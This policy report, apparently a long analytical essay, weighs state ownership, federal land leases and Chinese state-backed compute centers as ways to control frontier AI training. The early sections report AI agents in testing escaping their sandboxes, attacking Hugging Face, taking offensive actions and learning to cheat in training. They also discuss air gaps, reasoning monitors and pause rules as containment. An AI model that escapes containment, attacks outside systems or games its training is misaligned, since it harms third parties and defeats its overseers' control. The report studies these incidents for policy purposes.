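| OpenAI | Flaws in an internal service that could go online | The attack on Hugging Face, yes; the takeover of OpenAI's own cluster, no |
| Irregular, for Anthropic | An accidental open connection | Yes, if the tests had taken place inside the air-gapped site |
| AISI | Deliberate access | Yes, but AISI would have had to run a different test |

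Physically disconnecting a cluster from outside networks is more reliable than blocking connections in software, because an agent can't use a software flaw to get around a missing cable. But an air gap around a whole site doesn't stop agents inside from attacking other machines there, so a state facility would also need strong barriers between its own systems.

A law limited to the largest clusters might not have applied to Irregular or AISI. Testing a model takes far fewer chips than training it, and the sandbox where an agent acts can be in a different building from the chips that run the model. To cover these cases, the law would have to require companies and outside testers to do their riskiest tests at the state site. Hammond's Red tier, which included high-risk research as well as the largest runs, comes close to this.

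A regulator could require isolation from the internet without owning the site. Anthropic now asks outside partners to run cybersecurity tests offline by default and to check the isolation before each test. A licence could make both steps compulsory. State ownership would let officials check the isolation themselves, but AISI's experience suggests that they may also decide to allow internet access. Its researchers had a reason to do so, because an offline test can't show everything a model would do on the live internet. AISI now plans to require a justification each time a test is connected.

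Better monitoring might have helped as much as an air gap. OpenAI already had software that scanned its models' reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but had not applied it to these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face.

Isolating a model also doesn't change how it behaves. When Anthropic later edited a test transcript to make it clearer that Claude Mythos 5 was not in a simulation, the model still took offensive actions. An air gap would contain such a model during testing, but someone would still have to decide whether to release it.

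### Stopping a training run

A government that owns the cluster can stop a training run by switching off the machines, while a regulator has to order the company to stop and then check that it has. For finished models, at least, the difference may be small. eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* reports that the White House gave Anthropic a 90-minute ultimatum on June 12, 2026, three days after the public release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Fortune (2026), the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from the models, even those inside the United States. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) explains that Anthropic shut off access for every customer to be sure of complying.

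The government did this without owning any chips. It also did not publish the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), so outsiders had to rely largely on Anthropic's description. Export controls restrict who can receive a technology, but it is much less clear that they could stop an American company from training a model with American staff and keeping it to itself. Either government ownership of the cluster or a statute that let a regulator halt training would close that gap.

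Companies have also stopped training voluntarily. After its incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and in late August it was still holding back its largest planned run. Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement learning tasks for several weeks. In February it had discarded three days of training on another model after seeing signs that the model was learning to cheat.

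Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that neither company is stopping training altogether. Each decides for itself when to resume, knowing that its rivals may not have paused. Anthropic says it would welcome a verifiable system for slowing down together. A government that owned every frontier cluster could provide one by halting all the largest runs at once, though a regulator could also order every company to stop.

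If the state stops a training run, the developer can resume it elsewhere from the latest copy of the model saved during training. Suppose the state halts a run of 10^26 FLOP when it is 80 percent complete. A cluster of 16,000 H100-equivalents, far too small to count as frontier-scale, could finish the rest in 18 days using 8-bit arithmetic at 40 percent utilization. To make a halt last, the government would need custody of the saved copies as well as the chips. An air-gapped site would help, because the copies would be in the same building as the chips.

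Because of the air gap, nobody can switch the site off remotely, which is a small drawback. Hastings-Woodhouse would let the president order an immediate halt, but a designated person at the project would have to carry it out.

### Limiting the power of AI companies

Owning the clusters is a weak way for a government to limit private power. A developer's power comes from its models, customers, staff and money, and under Hammond's plan the companies would continue their own projects inside the government building. If OpenAI trained a model there and sold access to it from private data centers, it would be about as powerful as before.

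The state could do more by deciding who gets to use the machines. It could cap each developer's share of computing time, or give time to a start-up that could not afford a frontier cluster. A licensing agency can keep a company from growing, but it has no computing power to offer that company's rivals. The drawback is that officials would be choosing who competes at the frontier.

Senator Bernie Sanders has suggested that the government own half of each large AI company. That would give the public much more influence over the companies' profits and decisions than buying the chips those companies rent.

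### Politics, competition and pace

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued in June 2026 against every form of government ownership in AI, including minority stakes. He thinks innovation depends on many firms trying different things, and notes that some of today's leading AI companies were unknown a few years ago. He argues that government owners would have to pick which firms and technical approaches to support, and that companies would then put their effort into pleasing officials. He also cites OECD reports that state-owned enterprises are vulnerable to patronage and political interference.

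He also cites Alfred Kahn, the economist whom President Carter put in charge of the agency that regulated airline routes and fares. Kahn decided that the agency was so devoted to protecting existing airlines that the only remedy was to abolish it, and he helped do so.

A frontier-only monopoly would avoid some of this, because start-ups could keep their smaller clusters and improve their algorithms. The objection applies mostly to successful companies that outgrow the cutoff and then need an official's permission to expand. Kahn's agency regulated private airlines but didn't own them, so his experience is at least as good an argument against licensing AI clusters as against buying them. Thierer prefers broad taxes or regulations that apply generally.

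The objection that frontier AI would advance more slowly would not persuade supporters of MAGIC, who think AI is moving too fast and would welcome the slowdown. Hammond, who wanted the state to stay ahead of companies, would have to take the objection seriously.

Thierer also worries about political abuse. The Trump administration has used its golden share in U.S. Steel to keep an unprofitable Illinois plant open, and he expects officials with a stake in AI companies to pressure them in a similar way over what their models tell people. He quotes Greg Lukianoff, who runs a free speech organization, warning that a government monopoly on advanced AI could "dominate and distort the production of knowledge itself".

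A state that owned only the training clusters would decide whose training run went first, but it would not write the models' answers. When the US government cut off Anthropic's federal business in 2026, the company could sue and keep training on Amazon's chips in the meantime. If the government had owned the chips, it could have put Anthropic at the back of the queue and blamed the delay on maintenance. Anthropic would have found retaliation harder to prove, and it would have had no private cluster of that size to use instead.

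### One target for spies, and one signal to rivals

Hadshar and Davidson (2024), in *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, compare a single Western project to build artificial general intelligence with several competing ones. They think a single project could be more secure because spies would have fewer places to attack. The arithmetic is simple if we assume that each of n projects has the same independent chance p of losing its weights:

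**chance of at least one theft = 1 − (1 − p)^n**

If five projects each have an independent 10 percent chance of theft, the chance of at least one theft is 41 percent. A single project would be worse only if its own risk were higher than that. It might be, because every hostile spy agency would concentrate on it, and one success could give a rival the country's best model and all the research behind it. The government could instead help protect several projects without merging them. Frontier-only ownership also allows for several projects, since different developers could use different state sites. This would reduce the security advantage of state ownership, but a single theft would do less damage.

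The effect on China is even harder to predict. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, argue that a secret, centralized program could start a militarized race that the United States might lose. Winning would depend on building power plants and data centers quickly, which China does well. Chessen, a former diplomat, and Martell, the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, would prefer a civilian program like Apollo, partly because they expect secrecy to destroy public trust in AI.

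Hadshar and Davidson are less certain about the race. A faster American project might extend the US lead so far that China had less reason to race, or it might make China speed up. A monopoly would also reduce racing among Western developers less than one might expect. They point out that teams inside one project can still race each other, and that regulation can slow separate companies without a monopoly.

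State-owned clusters with commercial tenants would alarm China less than a secret weapons program, at least if China believed the official description. But it might not be able to tell whether an air-gapped building with armed guards held a commercial chatbot or a military project.

### A government with the strongest AI

Hadshar and Davidson, in a rough research note for the research organization Forethought, found it very unclear whether centralizing would be good or bad overall, but tentatively guessed that it would be bad because of the risk from concentrated power. A government already has an army, police and courts. If it also controlled the only machines able to train the strongest AI, fewer people outside it could refuse a president's demands, as Anthropic did in 2026.

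A government could limit its role to pre-training a general model, which it would give to several companies to post-train and sell. The government would then have no products of its own, and the companies would still compete. But reinforcement learning now takes so much computing power that the companies might need frontier-scale clusters for post-training. If the law let them have those clusters, they could use them for pre-training too.

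Hastings-Woodhouse offers the most detailed safeguards for a centralized project. Congress would create a civilian board of technical experts with authority over the training and internal use of the largest models. Its members could be chosen like those of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms, with at most three of the five seats going to any one party. The Department of Energy can reject the safety board's advice, but the AI project would have to follow its board's decisions.

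Developers would have to convince the board before pre-training, before post-training, before any internal use, and before giving the model access to more systems. Each time, they would present a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe enough. Each step would need approval from more than a simple majority of the board.

Any member of the technical staff could also demand an immediate pause, which a designated colleague would carry out. That colleague would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people, and the board would make the final decision on whether to resume.

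Hastings-Woodhouse would put auditing and risk estimation in separate teams, perhaps with a special inspector general as auditor. The people who manage a risk would have less chance to play it down. Staff who disagreed with a safety decision could take it to a panel outside their chain of command, as they can at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A surrogate could argue the case to keep the employee anonymous.

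These rules fit the failure at OpenAI well, where staff saw a warning sign in late May that didn't reach the right leaders. But they don't depend on state ownership. OpenAI has since introduced a similar rule for its most severe alerts, under which staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Congress could also require boards, audits and protected dissent at private companies. Hastings-Woodhouse argues that a government project could set one standard for pausing without worrying about less careful competitors. A law that applied to every developer would have the same clear advantage over voluntary company policies.

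The safeguards also do little about concentrated power, a problem Hastings-Woodhouse explicitly leaves to others. The board would judge whether a model is technically safe and, as far as possible, stay out of decisions about its strategic use. It could stop the president from deploying a model that might escape human control, but not from using one that reliably follows instructions against political opponents.

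### Evidence and trust

Some of these disagreements are factual, and a government could investigate them before it bought anything. It could hire the same hackers to attack a national laboratory's computer and a company's cluster, and compare the results. It could run the same tests with and without internet access to find out how much an air gap hides. China's reaction is also a factual question, but nobody can test it safely in advance.

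Evidence of this kind would do little to settle who should hold the power. Supporters and opponents of state ownership can agree on everything that happened between Anthropic and the Pentagon and still disagree about whether it shows a private company overruling an elected government on a military matter or a government punishing a company for keeping to its principles.

Someone who trusts neither the company nor the government might prefer to divide control of the largest clusters between them. The company would own and run the machines, and a resident inspector would have to approve each large run, much like the National Security Agency's two-person rule. The company could not train a frontier model there without the government's knowledge, nor could the government do so without the company's help. This form of custody would work only while the company still owned the machines.

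## Private data centers on US federal land

Since 2025, the US government has offered companies federal land for very large AI data centers. The government keeps ownership of the land, while the companies pay for and own the buildings and chips. Four of the five main sites once housed government-owned plants that made material for nuclear weapons. As landlord, the government could write many of a licensing agency's powers into its contract with a data center's developer. So far, it seems to have used the land mainly to get data centers built faster.

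### From Executive Order 14141 to its replacement

President Biden signed Executive Order 14141 on January 14, 2025, six days before he left office. *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025) required the Defense and Energy Departments to each look for at least three sites where a company could have a "frontier AI data center" running by the end of 2027. The order defined this as a data center that could develop, "within a reasonable time frame", a model that roughly matches or surpasses the state of the art.

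That is close to the 1946 Act's test for nuclear plants, which also left the period of time unspecified. The 2025 standard is the best model of the day rather than a bomb's worth of plutonium, so it rises as the frontier advances. The state owned any plant that met the 1946 test, whereas a company planning a data center that met the 2025 test could apply to lease federal land and own what it built there.

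Companies would have paid for everything, including the market value of the land, the environmental reviews and the eventual dismantling. They would also have needed enough new clean power to match their electricity use hour by hour. The order told the two departments to seek several other lease terms, as far as their legal authority allowed:

- The company would meet federal standards for cyber, physical and supply-chain security, which would also protect model weights at the site.
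- It would sign an agreement with the AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, to help evaluate models that anyone developed, ran or stored there.
- It would report its investors and limit the role of any whom the departments considered a security risk.
- It would offer the government its models for national security work on terms at least as good as the market's.
- It would plan to rent computing power that frontier training didn't need to start-ups and small firms on equal terms.

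Applicants also had to describe the frontier training they planned, so officials would have known about it before construction began. But none of these terms let the government stop a training run. The testing was to be "collaborative", and the institute would have had no veto over what happened afterward.

President Trump revoked Biden's order in July 2025. The replacement, *Executive Order on Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (ETO Agora), offers loans, loan guarantees, grants and tax incentives to large projects and speeds up environmental reviews. It has no equivalent of Biden's terms on model testing, investors or start-ups. A department could still ask for such terms in a lease, but the president no longer requires it to.

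The new order also directs the Defense Department to lease land on military bases to data center companies through competitions. In October 2025 the Air Force invited proposals for about 3,100 acres on five bases. The ownership model is the same as at the Energy Department's sites, but the landlord is the military, which already guards the bases.

### The Energy Department's sites

The Department of Energy listed 16 possible sites in April 2025 and in July picked four of them to offer to developers: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah and Savannah River. The largest project is at Portsmouth, Ohio, which was on the list but not among the four.

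| Site | Developer | Planned data center | Planned power | Latest known position (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth, Ohio | SB Energy | 10 GW, partly on private land | 9.2 GW of gas | Some land cleared, no foundations (November) |
| Paducah, Kentucky | Brookfield | 1.8 GW | 2 GW of gas, 2.6 GW of batteries | Developer chosen (July), lease not yet complete (August) |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | Amentum | 1 GW | About 2 GW, gas first and nuclear later | Lease negotiations (July) |
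| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | None | None | None | Proposals turned down for now (August) |
| Idaho National Laboratory | None known | Unknown | Unknown | Unclear |

The investment firm Brookfield will develop and operate the data center at Paducah, a uranium enrichment plant that closed in 2013, and the energy company NextEra will build and own the power supply. According to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026), private investors will put in more than $100 billion, and construction should finish in 2031. After cooling and other overhead, the campus could power about as much computing equipment as Colossus 2 does today, but that amount may be well behind the frontier by 2031. The announcement names no AI company as a tenant, so it is too early to tell whether anyone will train frontier models there.

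The government has its own reasons to want a tenant at Paducah. The site is contaminated and has few other uses, and a developer brings jobs and new power plants. ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026) reports that the Department of Energy expects cleanup to last until 2065 and cost about $17 billion.

Savannah River, which made plutonium and tritium for nuclear weapons, belongs to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department that maintains the weapons. In July 2026, NNSA chose the engineering contractor Amentum to negotiate a phased lease (NNSA, 2026). This was not a final award, and any agreement must still pass safety and security evaluations. Neither this announcement nor the one for Paducah gives the rent, the length of the lease or any security rules for the models.

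In October 2025, the department offered two parcels at Oak Ridge, one of which included part of the site of K-25, a plant that enriched uranium for atomic bombs. Companies sent proposals, but Pounds reports in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* that the department turned them down for now to concentrate on leases at Portsmouth and Paducah. It hasn't ruled out a data center at Oak Ridge later. The 890-square-mile Idaho site has plenty of room, but it is unclear whether the department has found a developer.

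### Portsmouth's many owners

Ownership can become complicated when the government supplies only the land. In March 2026, the Department of Energy (2026) said it was leasing land at the former Portsmouth enrichment plant to an affiliate of SB Energy, which belongs to the Japanese company SoftBank. The affiliate would also pay to speed up the site's cleanup.

In August, OpenAI agreed to rent most of the planned campus for 20 years. SB Energy will build, own and operate the data center, with Nvidia as the only supplier of AI computing equipment, according to *Kirkland Advises SB Energy on 20-Year Lease with OpenAI* (2026) by Kirkland & Ellis, the law firm that advised on the deal. Nvidia has also guaranteed up to $105 billion in case OpenAI can't pay.

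OpenAI's share is about 8 gigawatts for computing equipment. With chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2, that would power roughly 9.5 million H100-equivalents, almost twice the present total of the five largest sites. Newer chips would raise the figure. The first 800 megawatts should be ready in 2028, and the rest by 2032.

The US government may also own part of the power supply. *Route 23, Ohio* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes SB Energy's stock market filing on a plan for 9.2 gigawatts of gas plants. A venture of the Commerce Department and an entity of the Japan Bank for International Cooperation would own the plants, and a SoftBank affiliate would run them. The government would then have a stake in the plants without owning any of the chips they power. But SB Energy states that it has no agreement with any government body on funding, building or owning the plants.

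It is not certain how much of the campus will be on federal land. *A company's plan for a massive data center complex in Pike County* (Forster, 2026) describes a permit application that places the whole 10-gigawatt complex on about 1,016 acres of private land, mostly farms around the old plant. An SB Energy spokesperson told Forster that the company would use both federal and private land but had not settled the layout. In August, *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus* (Forster, 2026) reported that it was still unclear where OpenAI's first buildings would go. SB Energy's *FAST-41 Initiation Notice Portsmouth Data Center*, an application for faster federal permits, describes the complex as "next to" the department's site.

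This affects how much control the department has, because it is not the landlord of a building on a neighboring farm. Unless its agreement with SB Energy covers the whole campus, any condition in the federal lease would apply only on the federal land.

Federal land also has a tax advantage, though it may be small. SB Energy would owe no property tax on land the department owns, but a draft agreement from Pike County (2026) would exempt each data center building from property tax for 15 years, in return for payments of $1.5 billion if the company builds all 17 planned buildings. The draft covers land "at and around" the campus, so it doesn't seem to favor federal land over land nearby.

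### Machines at the national laboratories

The Energy Department also has smaller AI machines in its own laboratories, where the government has a larger role. It has traditionally bought its supercomputers and given time on them to scientists who apply. In October 2025 it announced several new machines under a different arrangement, in which companies provide much of the money.

Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, is to get two machines in a partnership with Nvidia and Oracle: Solstice, with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and Equinox, with 10,000. Oak Ridge is to get two machines with AMD chips, Lux and Discovery, in a partnership worth about $1 billion. An Energy Department official told Reuters that the department would host the AMD machines, the companies would provide the equipment and capital, and both sides would share the computing power. It is less clear who will own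 Solstice.

If Solstice's chips are like the B200, the machine will have the computing power of about 225,000 H100s. Fairwater Atlanta has more than three times that much, and Colossus 2 more than six times. Solstice could still complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about a week, assuming the run used the whole machine, with 8-bit arithmetic and 40 percent utilization. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less computation than that. A publicly hosted machine could therefore train a strong model, although laboratory scientists would be unable to use it for their own work during the run.

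In November 2025, President Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, a plan to connect the computers and scientific data of the Department of Energy's national laboratories with private computing power. The department will use the combined platform to train AI for scientific research. Laboratory staff and approved partners from universities and companies can take part. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were among 24 organizations that signed agreements that December. The order compares the mission's urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's, but it doesn't limit what companies may build or train elsewhere.

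For the Department of Energy, the clearest advantage of the Oak Ridge arrangement over Portsmouth is a share of the computing power, which it doesn't seem to get at Portsmouth. *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026), the department's announcement of the Portsmouth campus, describes a data center that "could have dedicated support" for research on fusion, quantum computing and national security. That is much weaker than a right to a fixed number of computing hours.

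### Faster permits in return for security

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposed a more demanding deal in early 2025. The government would set up "Special Compute Zones" for clusters of at least 5 gigawatts, on federal land and in other places where companies could build quickly. It would speed up permits and help finance new power plants. In return, the leading AI and computing companies would have to protect their technology against foreign spies.

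IFP argues that competition leads AI companies to spend too little on security, even though the whole country would suffer if China stole a frontier model. A company that spends heavily on security may fall behind rivals that don't. The government could correct this by giving secure companies something they want more than the money they would save by spending less on security.

Data center developers most want electricity soon. IFP estimates that an H100 data center costs about $45,000 per chip, or $11,250 a year over four years, and that power costs only 5 percent of that. A chip that waits a month for a power connection therefore wastes about $940, while a whole year of electricity costs about $560. A discount on power would be a weak incentive compared with an early connection.

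IFP thought Biden's order had the right idea but did too little to speed up permits, wrongly insisted on clean energy, and set security requirements that were too weak. Trump's order dealt with the first two complaints but dropped the security terms altogether. The unpublished leases may contain strong security rules, but on the public evidence the government has been offering the benefits without asking for much security in return.

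Portsmouth is the only one of the five sites large enough to meet IFP's minimum. A threshold that high would limit the policy to clusters that are frontier-scale when they open, although a zone that took years to fill might no longer be frontier-scale by the time it was full.

### Public ownership on public land

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, would prefer no data centers on public land. If Congress won't ban them, its *Enact Enforceable Conditions on Data Center Development on Federal Land and Waters* recommends that public research institutions own and operate all of them and use them only for public research. Under the proposal, that research could not support weapons, predictive policing or immigration enforcement.

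Congress probably has the legal power to do this. The Constitution's Property Clause gives it broad power over federal land, so it could set the terms for using that land without taking anyone's existing cluster. In practice, the proposal would end the present program. All three projects with a chosen developer plan to use gas, which AI Now would prohibit, and none would be publicly owned. The ban on weapons research would also be awkward to apply at Savannah River, because the agency in charge of the site maintains the nuclear arsenal.

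AI Now's rule would apply to data centers of any size on federal land, but not to those on private land. AI Now wants public computing for research that doesn't depend on ever bigger models. That may be a good use of public land, but it wouldn't give the state control of frontier training, because OpenAI could train the same models on nearby private farmland.

AI Now also wants local communities to be able to refuse a project that draws on local water or power lines. Public facilities on federal land are generally exempt from local zoning. The Society of Environmental Journalists' digest *Trump Admin Is Repurposing Federal Land for A.I. Data Centers* (2026) lists overcoming growing local opposition among the administration's motives. If Congress gave communities a veto, federal land would lose much of its appeal to developers, and the government would have less to bargain with.

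### What a landlord can control

A landlord has only the powers given by the lease and by landlord-tenant law. The tenant normally has possession, so the landlord can't walk in and switch off the machines. If the tenant breaks an important term, the landlord can end the lease, usually after giving the tenant time to fix the breach. An evicted company could take its chips with it, leaving the government with an empty building.

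Eviction is too drastic for most disputes. An unapproved training run might last a week, and a government is unlikely to respond by closing a campus that cost $100 billion and supplies power to the local grid. Lenders and guarantors would also resist a closure. Smaller penalties, such as fines or a temporary halt to new work, would be more credible, but the lease would have to include them.

The government appears to have more power as a landlord on military land, but large data center leases will probably omit the clause that gives it that power. Section 2667 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, the main law on leasing military land, requires leases to let the government revoke them at any time, unless the secretary of the military service leaves that clause out in the public interest. Few banks would finance a multibillion-dollar building that the tenant could lose without warning.

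Like data center licences, leases apply to the AI company only indirectly. At Portsmouth, the department's tenant is an SB Energy affiliate, but OpenAI will decide which models to train. A federal condition on training would have to be carried over from the department's lease into OpenAI's lease, which OpenAI has already signed.

Changing the lease terms after signing could be expensive for the government. In *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996), the Supreme Court held the government liable when a new law broke its contractual promises to savings banks. Tenants could make a similar claim if Congress singled out the data center leases and added a veto over training. Their claim would be much weaker against a general law that applied to every large cluster. Adding conditions is therefore cheapest before a lease is signed, which is probably still possible at Savannah River, Idaho and Oak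 Ridge.

With the right terms, a lease could give the government custody of a data center without ownership. It could place federal inspectors on site, require approval for training runs above a set size, and authorize an official to cut the power. It could also protect the tenant by limiting the reasons for which the government may use these powers. After what happened to Anthropic in 2026, a developer would have good reason to insist on such limits.

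The difficulty is getting companies to accept federal conditions. None of the five largest AI sites is on federal land, and SB Energy already has options on enough farmland to build its complex without the department. A company will agree to the conditions only if the site is worth more to it than the freedom it gives up. Opening sooner could be worth a lot. By the earlier estimate, a site like New Carlisle would earn about $14 billion a year in rent, so opening six months sooner would bring in $7 billion. Most companies would probably accept expensive security for that. They would be much less likely to accept a veto over training, since a delay could make a developer lose its lead.

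Voluntary leases can therefore improve security at some frontier sites, but they can't give the government control over all frontier training. For that, Congress would have to ban the largest training runs everywhere except on land leased from the federal government. This would be Hammond's plan, except that companies would own the machines. The government would avoid the $150 billion purchase and the yearly cost of new chips, and companies couldn't avoid the lease terms by building on private land nearby.

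## State-backed computing centers in China

Public money has helped build most of China's data centers, and state-owned telecom companies own about a third of data center capacity. Dozens of cities have also backed their own AI computing centers. But private companies seem to control most of the largest AI chip clusters. This is nearly the reverse of Hammond's plan, under which the state would own the largest training sites and leave the rest of the industry alone.

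### Who pays and who owns

China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* lists four main sources of money: companies' own investment, government budgets, the mostly state-controlled banks, and financial markets, including state-backed venture funds. One project can draw on several of these, so state funding doesn't imply state ownership. The Jakarta Post's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centers, sources say* (2025), a Reuters report, puts state funding for AI data center projects at more than $100 billion since 2021, some of which went to private companies.

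Private spending is now much larger than state funding. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi report in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (2026) that Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together invested $20 billion in the second quarter of 2026. At that rate, the three would match almost five years of state funding in 15 months, although not all of their investment is for AI. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, spends even more. Aesop Academy (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that ByteDance was considering spending up to $70 billion in 2026.

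Everlyn and colleagues estimate that ByteDance occupies about a fifth of China's data center capacity and rents nearly all of it. Large tenants usually install their own chips, so ByteDance can own a cluster in a building that belongs to a state telecom company. ByteDance's fifth of capacity can therefore overlap with the telecom companies' third. Both shares also include data centers that do no AI work.

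### East Data West Computing

The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the central government's economic planning agency, launched the best-known state program, East Data West Computing, in 2022. China Briefing's *Eastern Data, Western Computing* describes a plan for eight computing hubs containing ten "data center clusters". A cluster in this program is an area with many data centers, and it may or may not include a training cluster. Three hubs are in the east, around Beijing, Shanghai and the cities of Guangdong, and five are in the west, in Chengdu-Chongqing, Guizhou, Gansu, Ningxia and Inner Mongolia.

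In 2022 the east had 80 percent of China's computing capacity, while the west had 70 percent of its renewable energy. The NDRC wanted western data centers to take over work that could wait and eastern ones to handle tasks that needed an instant response. It also hoped to bring investment to poorer provinces. More recently, Beijing has wanted the western sites to use up surplus wind and solar power, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

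Cheap electricity is a weaker reason to move AI computing than it seems. The NDRC pointed out that electricity can be 70 percent of a data center's operating costs, but Irene and Nick object in *“Eastern Data, Western Compute” is Fake* that operating costs leave out the building and the chips. They cite an estimate that electricity is about 5 percent of the three-year cost of a 400-megawatt AI site, the same share that the Institute for Progress found for American sites. Most of the capacity has stayed near the big cities. An official list of the provinces with the most computing starts with Hebei, Guangdong and Jiangsu, all in the east, followed by Guizhou and Inner Mongolia.

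Investment figures for the program vary with what they include. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) gives 43.5 billion yuan of direct investment in the first two years. Total Telecom reports an official total of over 200 billion yuan (about $28 billion) for all investment linked to the hubs by mid-2024. Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026) reports that the NDRC expects 4 trillion yuan ($589 billion) of new direct investment in computing networks across the country from 2026 to 2030, mostly from companies.

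Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026) reports that the country's AI computing capacity reached 2,185 EFLOPS in June 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier. One EFLOPS is 10^18 operations a second. The published total doesn't specify the number format. If the government counted 16-bit operations, the total equals about 2.2 million H100s, less than half the capacity of the five largest American sites. If it counted 8-bit operations, the total equals about 1.1 million. The total covers the whole country, including private companies' machines.

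### Intelligent computing centers

Chinese officials call a data center with AI chips an "intelligent computing center". Hanso counts 60 in 2023. By late 2024, nearly 150 were operating and nearly 400 more were planned or under construction, according to a state newspaper that Irene and Nick cite.

Typically, a local government offers subsidies, cheap rent or tax breaks, and a technology company or state-owned enterprise builds and runs the center. Sinolytics found in *China's AI compute centers* that more than 30 cities were developing them in late 2025. Some are joint projects between private and state companies. For example, *Alibaba and China Telecom Launch Data Center with 10,000 Zhenwu AI Chips* (Joshi, 2026) describes a site in southern China where Alibaba partnered with a state telecom company and supplied chips it had designed itself. It is unclear which of the two owns the chips.

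Most of the centers are far below frontier scale. China Mobile, another state telecom company, opened one of the larger ones in 2024 in Hohhot, Inner Mongolia. Yicai Global reports that it had about 20,000 AI chips, 85 percent of them Chinese, and a speed of 6.7 EFLOPS. In 16-bit arithmetic, that equals about 6,800 H100s, less than 1 percent of the computing power of Microsoft's site in Atlanta. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* describes a group of planned sites, mostly in Xinjiang and Qinghai, that would average about 3,000 chips each.

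Officials promote the centers for film rendering, self-driving cars and finance as well as for training models. Many builders expected government bodies and state-owned firms to be their main customers, according to W.Media's *China to build national cloud service to sell excess computing power*. Cities also give AI companies vouchers for computing time. In western China, many sites still mainly store data or run ordinary software.

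### Idle machines

Many of the expected customers never came. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough* reports that some data centers in western China use only 20 to 30 percent of their capacity, compared with an official goal of at least 60 percent. TechRadar, summarizing an investigation by MIT Technology Review, cites local reports that up to 80 percent of China's new AI computing capacity was idle.

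These figures are hard to compare because "idle" can mean an empty rack, a server that nobody has rented, or a rented chip that isn't running anything. At one center outside a western city, less than half the rack space was in use and the installed servers were busy less than 30 percent of the time, so the center ran at less than 15 percent of its full capacity. It still cost over 30 million yuan ($4.4 million) a year to run. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* cites a higher rack occupancy, about 76 percent, for the district around Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia.

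Local officials had reasons to build computing centers even without customers, since construction raised regional output and might help their careers. An HSBC analyst quoted in The Star's *China sees glut of AI data centres* (2024) said the idle sites of some government-backed companies were often far from the biggest cities or too small for mainstream demand.

Mismatched chips added to the problem. Developers have to adapt software written for Nvidia's chips before it runs well on Huawei's. In ordinary training, a cluster with several kinds of chip tends to run at the speed of the slowest. A hundred centers with 3,000 chips each have as many chips as one site with 300,000, but they can't train a large model together in the ordinary way without very fast links between them. Training methods that need less communication between sites might eventually make such centers more useful.

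China has a shortage of AI capacity despite a high vacancy rate in its computing centers. Everlyn and colleagues attribute this to an industry that developed by serving many small customers, whereas AI developers want a few very large sites. A high vacancy rate is therefore poor evidence that China has spare capacity for frontier training.

### Limits on new centers and a national network

President Xi Jinping rebuked local officials for overinvestment, asking whether every province had to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. In 2025 the NDRC began a nationwide assessment, tightened its scrutiny of projects planned after March 20, and banned local governments from taking part in small computing projects. The government also ruled out new large data centers in cities where existing ones run at less than half of capacity. The ban on small projects is a sort of size cutoff that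 takes local governments out of the part of the market Hammond would also have left to private owners.

The government is also trying to sell the surplus through a national computing platform. By September 2026, the platform connected centers across 31 provincial-level regions and had over 200 suppliers and 10,000 business users. It is a marketplace, so the owners can keep their machines. Tom's Hardware identifies slow connections and incompatible hardware as the main obstacles.

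Nieuws.nl's *China bouwt landelijk netwerk van AI-datacenters* (2026), a Dutch report based on Bloomberg's sources, describes a plan by government agencies and state-owned firms to build a linked network of AI data centers, at a cost of about 2 trillion yuan over five years. An analyst quoted in RCR Wireless' *China's reported AIDC plan could put telcos at center of AI ecosystem* thought the network could give state telecom companies a central place in an industry that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent now dominate.

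In September 2026, the industry ministry announced that it could monitor computing power nationwide, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). It is unclear whether the monitoring covers private clusters. If it does, Beijing already has much of the information that the US Commerce Department wanted from its abandoned reporting rule.

### Chinese chips for state-funded sites

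In the fall of 2025, the Chinese authorities required new data centers that had received any state money to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, and officials would decide on the others case by case. Reuters' sources didn't know whether the rule applied to the whole country. The rule also affected private owners. One technology company with state funding had to suspend a project that was going to use Nvidia chips.

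The rule applies to companies that accept public help, much like a condition in a lease of US federal land. But such help is so common in China that the rule could cover a large part of the industry. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *A massive Chinese AI infrastructure push may lock Nvidia and AMD out* that the planned national network would also run mostly on Chinese chips.

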